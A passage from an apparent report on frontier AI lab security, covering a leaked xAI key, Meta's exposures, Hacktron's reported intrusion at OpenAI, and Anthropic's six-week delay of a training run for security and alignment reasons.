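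An xAI employee put a key to the company's private models in public code on GitHub in 2025. KrebsOnSecurity reported that the key still worked almost two months after the security company GitGuardian had warned the employee. The mistake was simpler than OpenAI's and took far longer to fix, which doesn't fit well with xAI's later assurance about motivated attackers. The evidence about Meta is mainly Hacktron's claim about an image upload and the 2023 leak of Meta's model weights, and neither reveals much about staff accounts in 2026.

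Other labs probably also have inexpensive ways in, because each company in these cases made at least one basic mistake with something it wanted to protect. The cases do not show that a small team could get from a public website to the main code repository at any of these companies. To find out, another lab would have to get its suppliers' permission, invite a team like Hacktron to try, and publish the result even if the team failed.

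### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it.

There is no good reason to connect the delay with Hacktron in particular. The break-in was at a competitor and had been public for 11 weeks, and Anthropic's own troubles in 2026 were enough to justify more work on security. The announcement came four days before the Financial Times report. Anthropic may have known by then that the assessments were unfavourable, but that is speculation.

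Six weeks is too short to take a lab from level 3 to level 4, but long enough to fix smaller things, such as accounts with too many permissions or suppliers with access they no longer need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise labs that may need the highest levels to start planning buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks now, even if they won't finish for years.

The delay also slightly postpones the creation of one very valuable target, since nobody can steal weights that Anthropic has not yet trained. It doesn't do the same for code and research ideas, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its engineers will keep adding to the kind of material that Hacktron reached at OpenAI.
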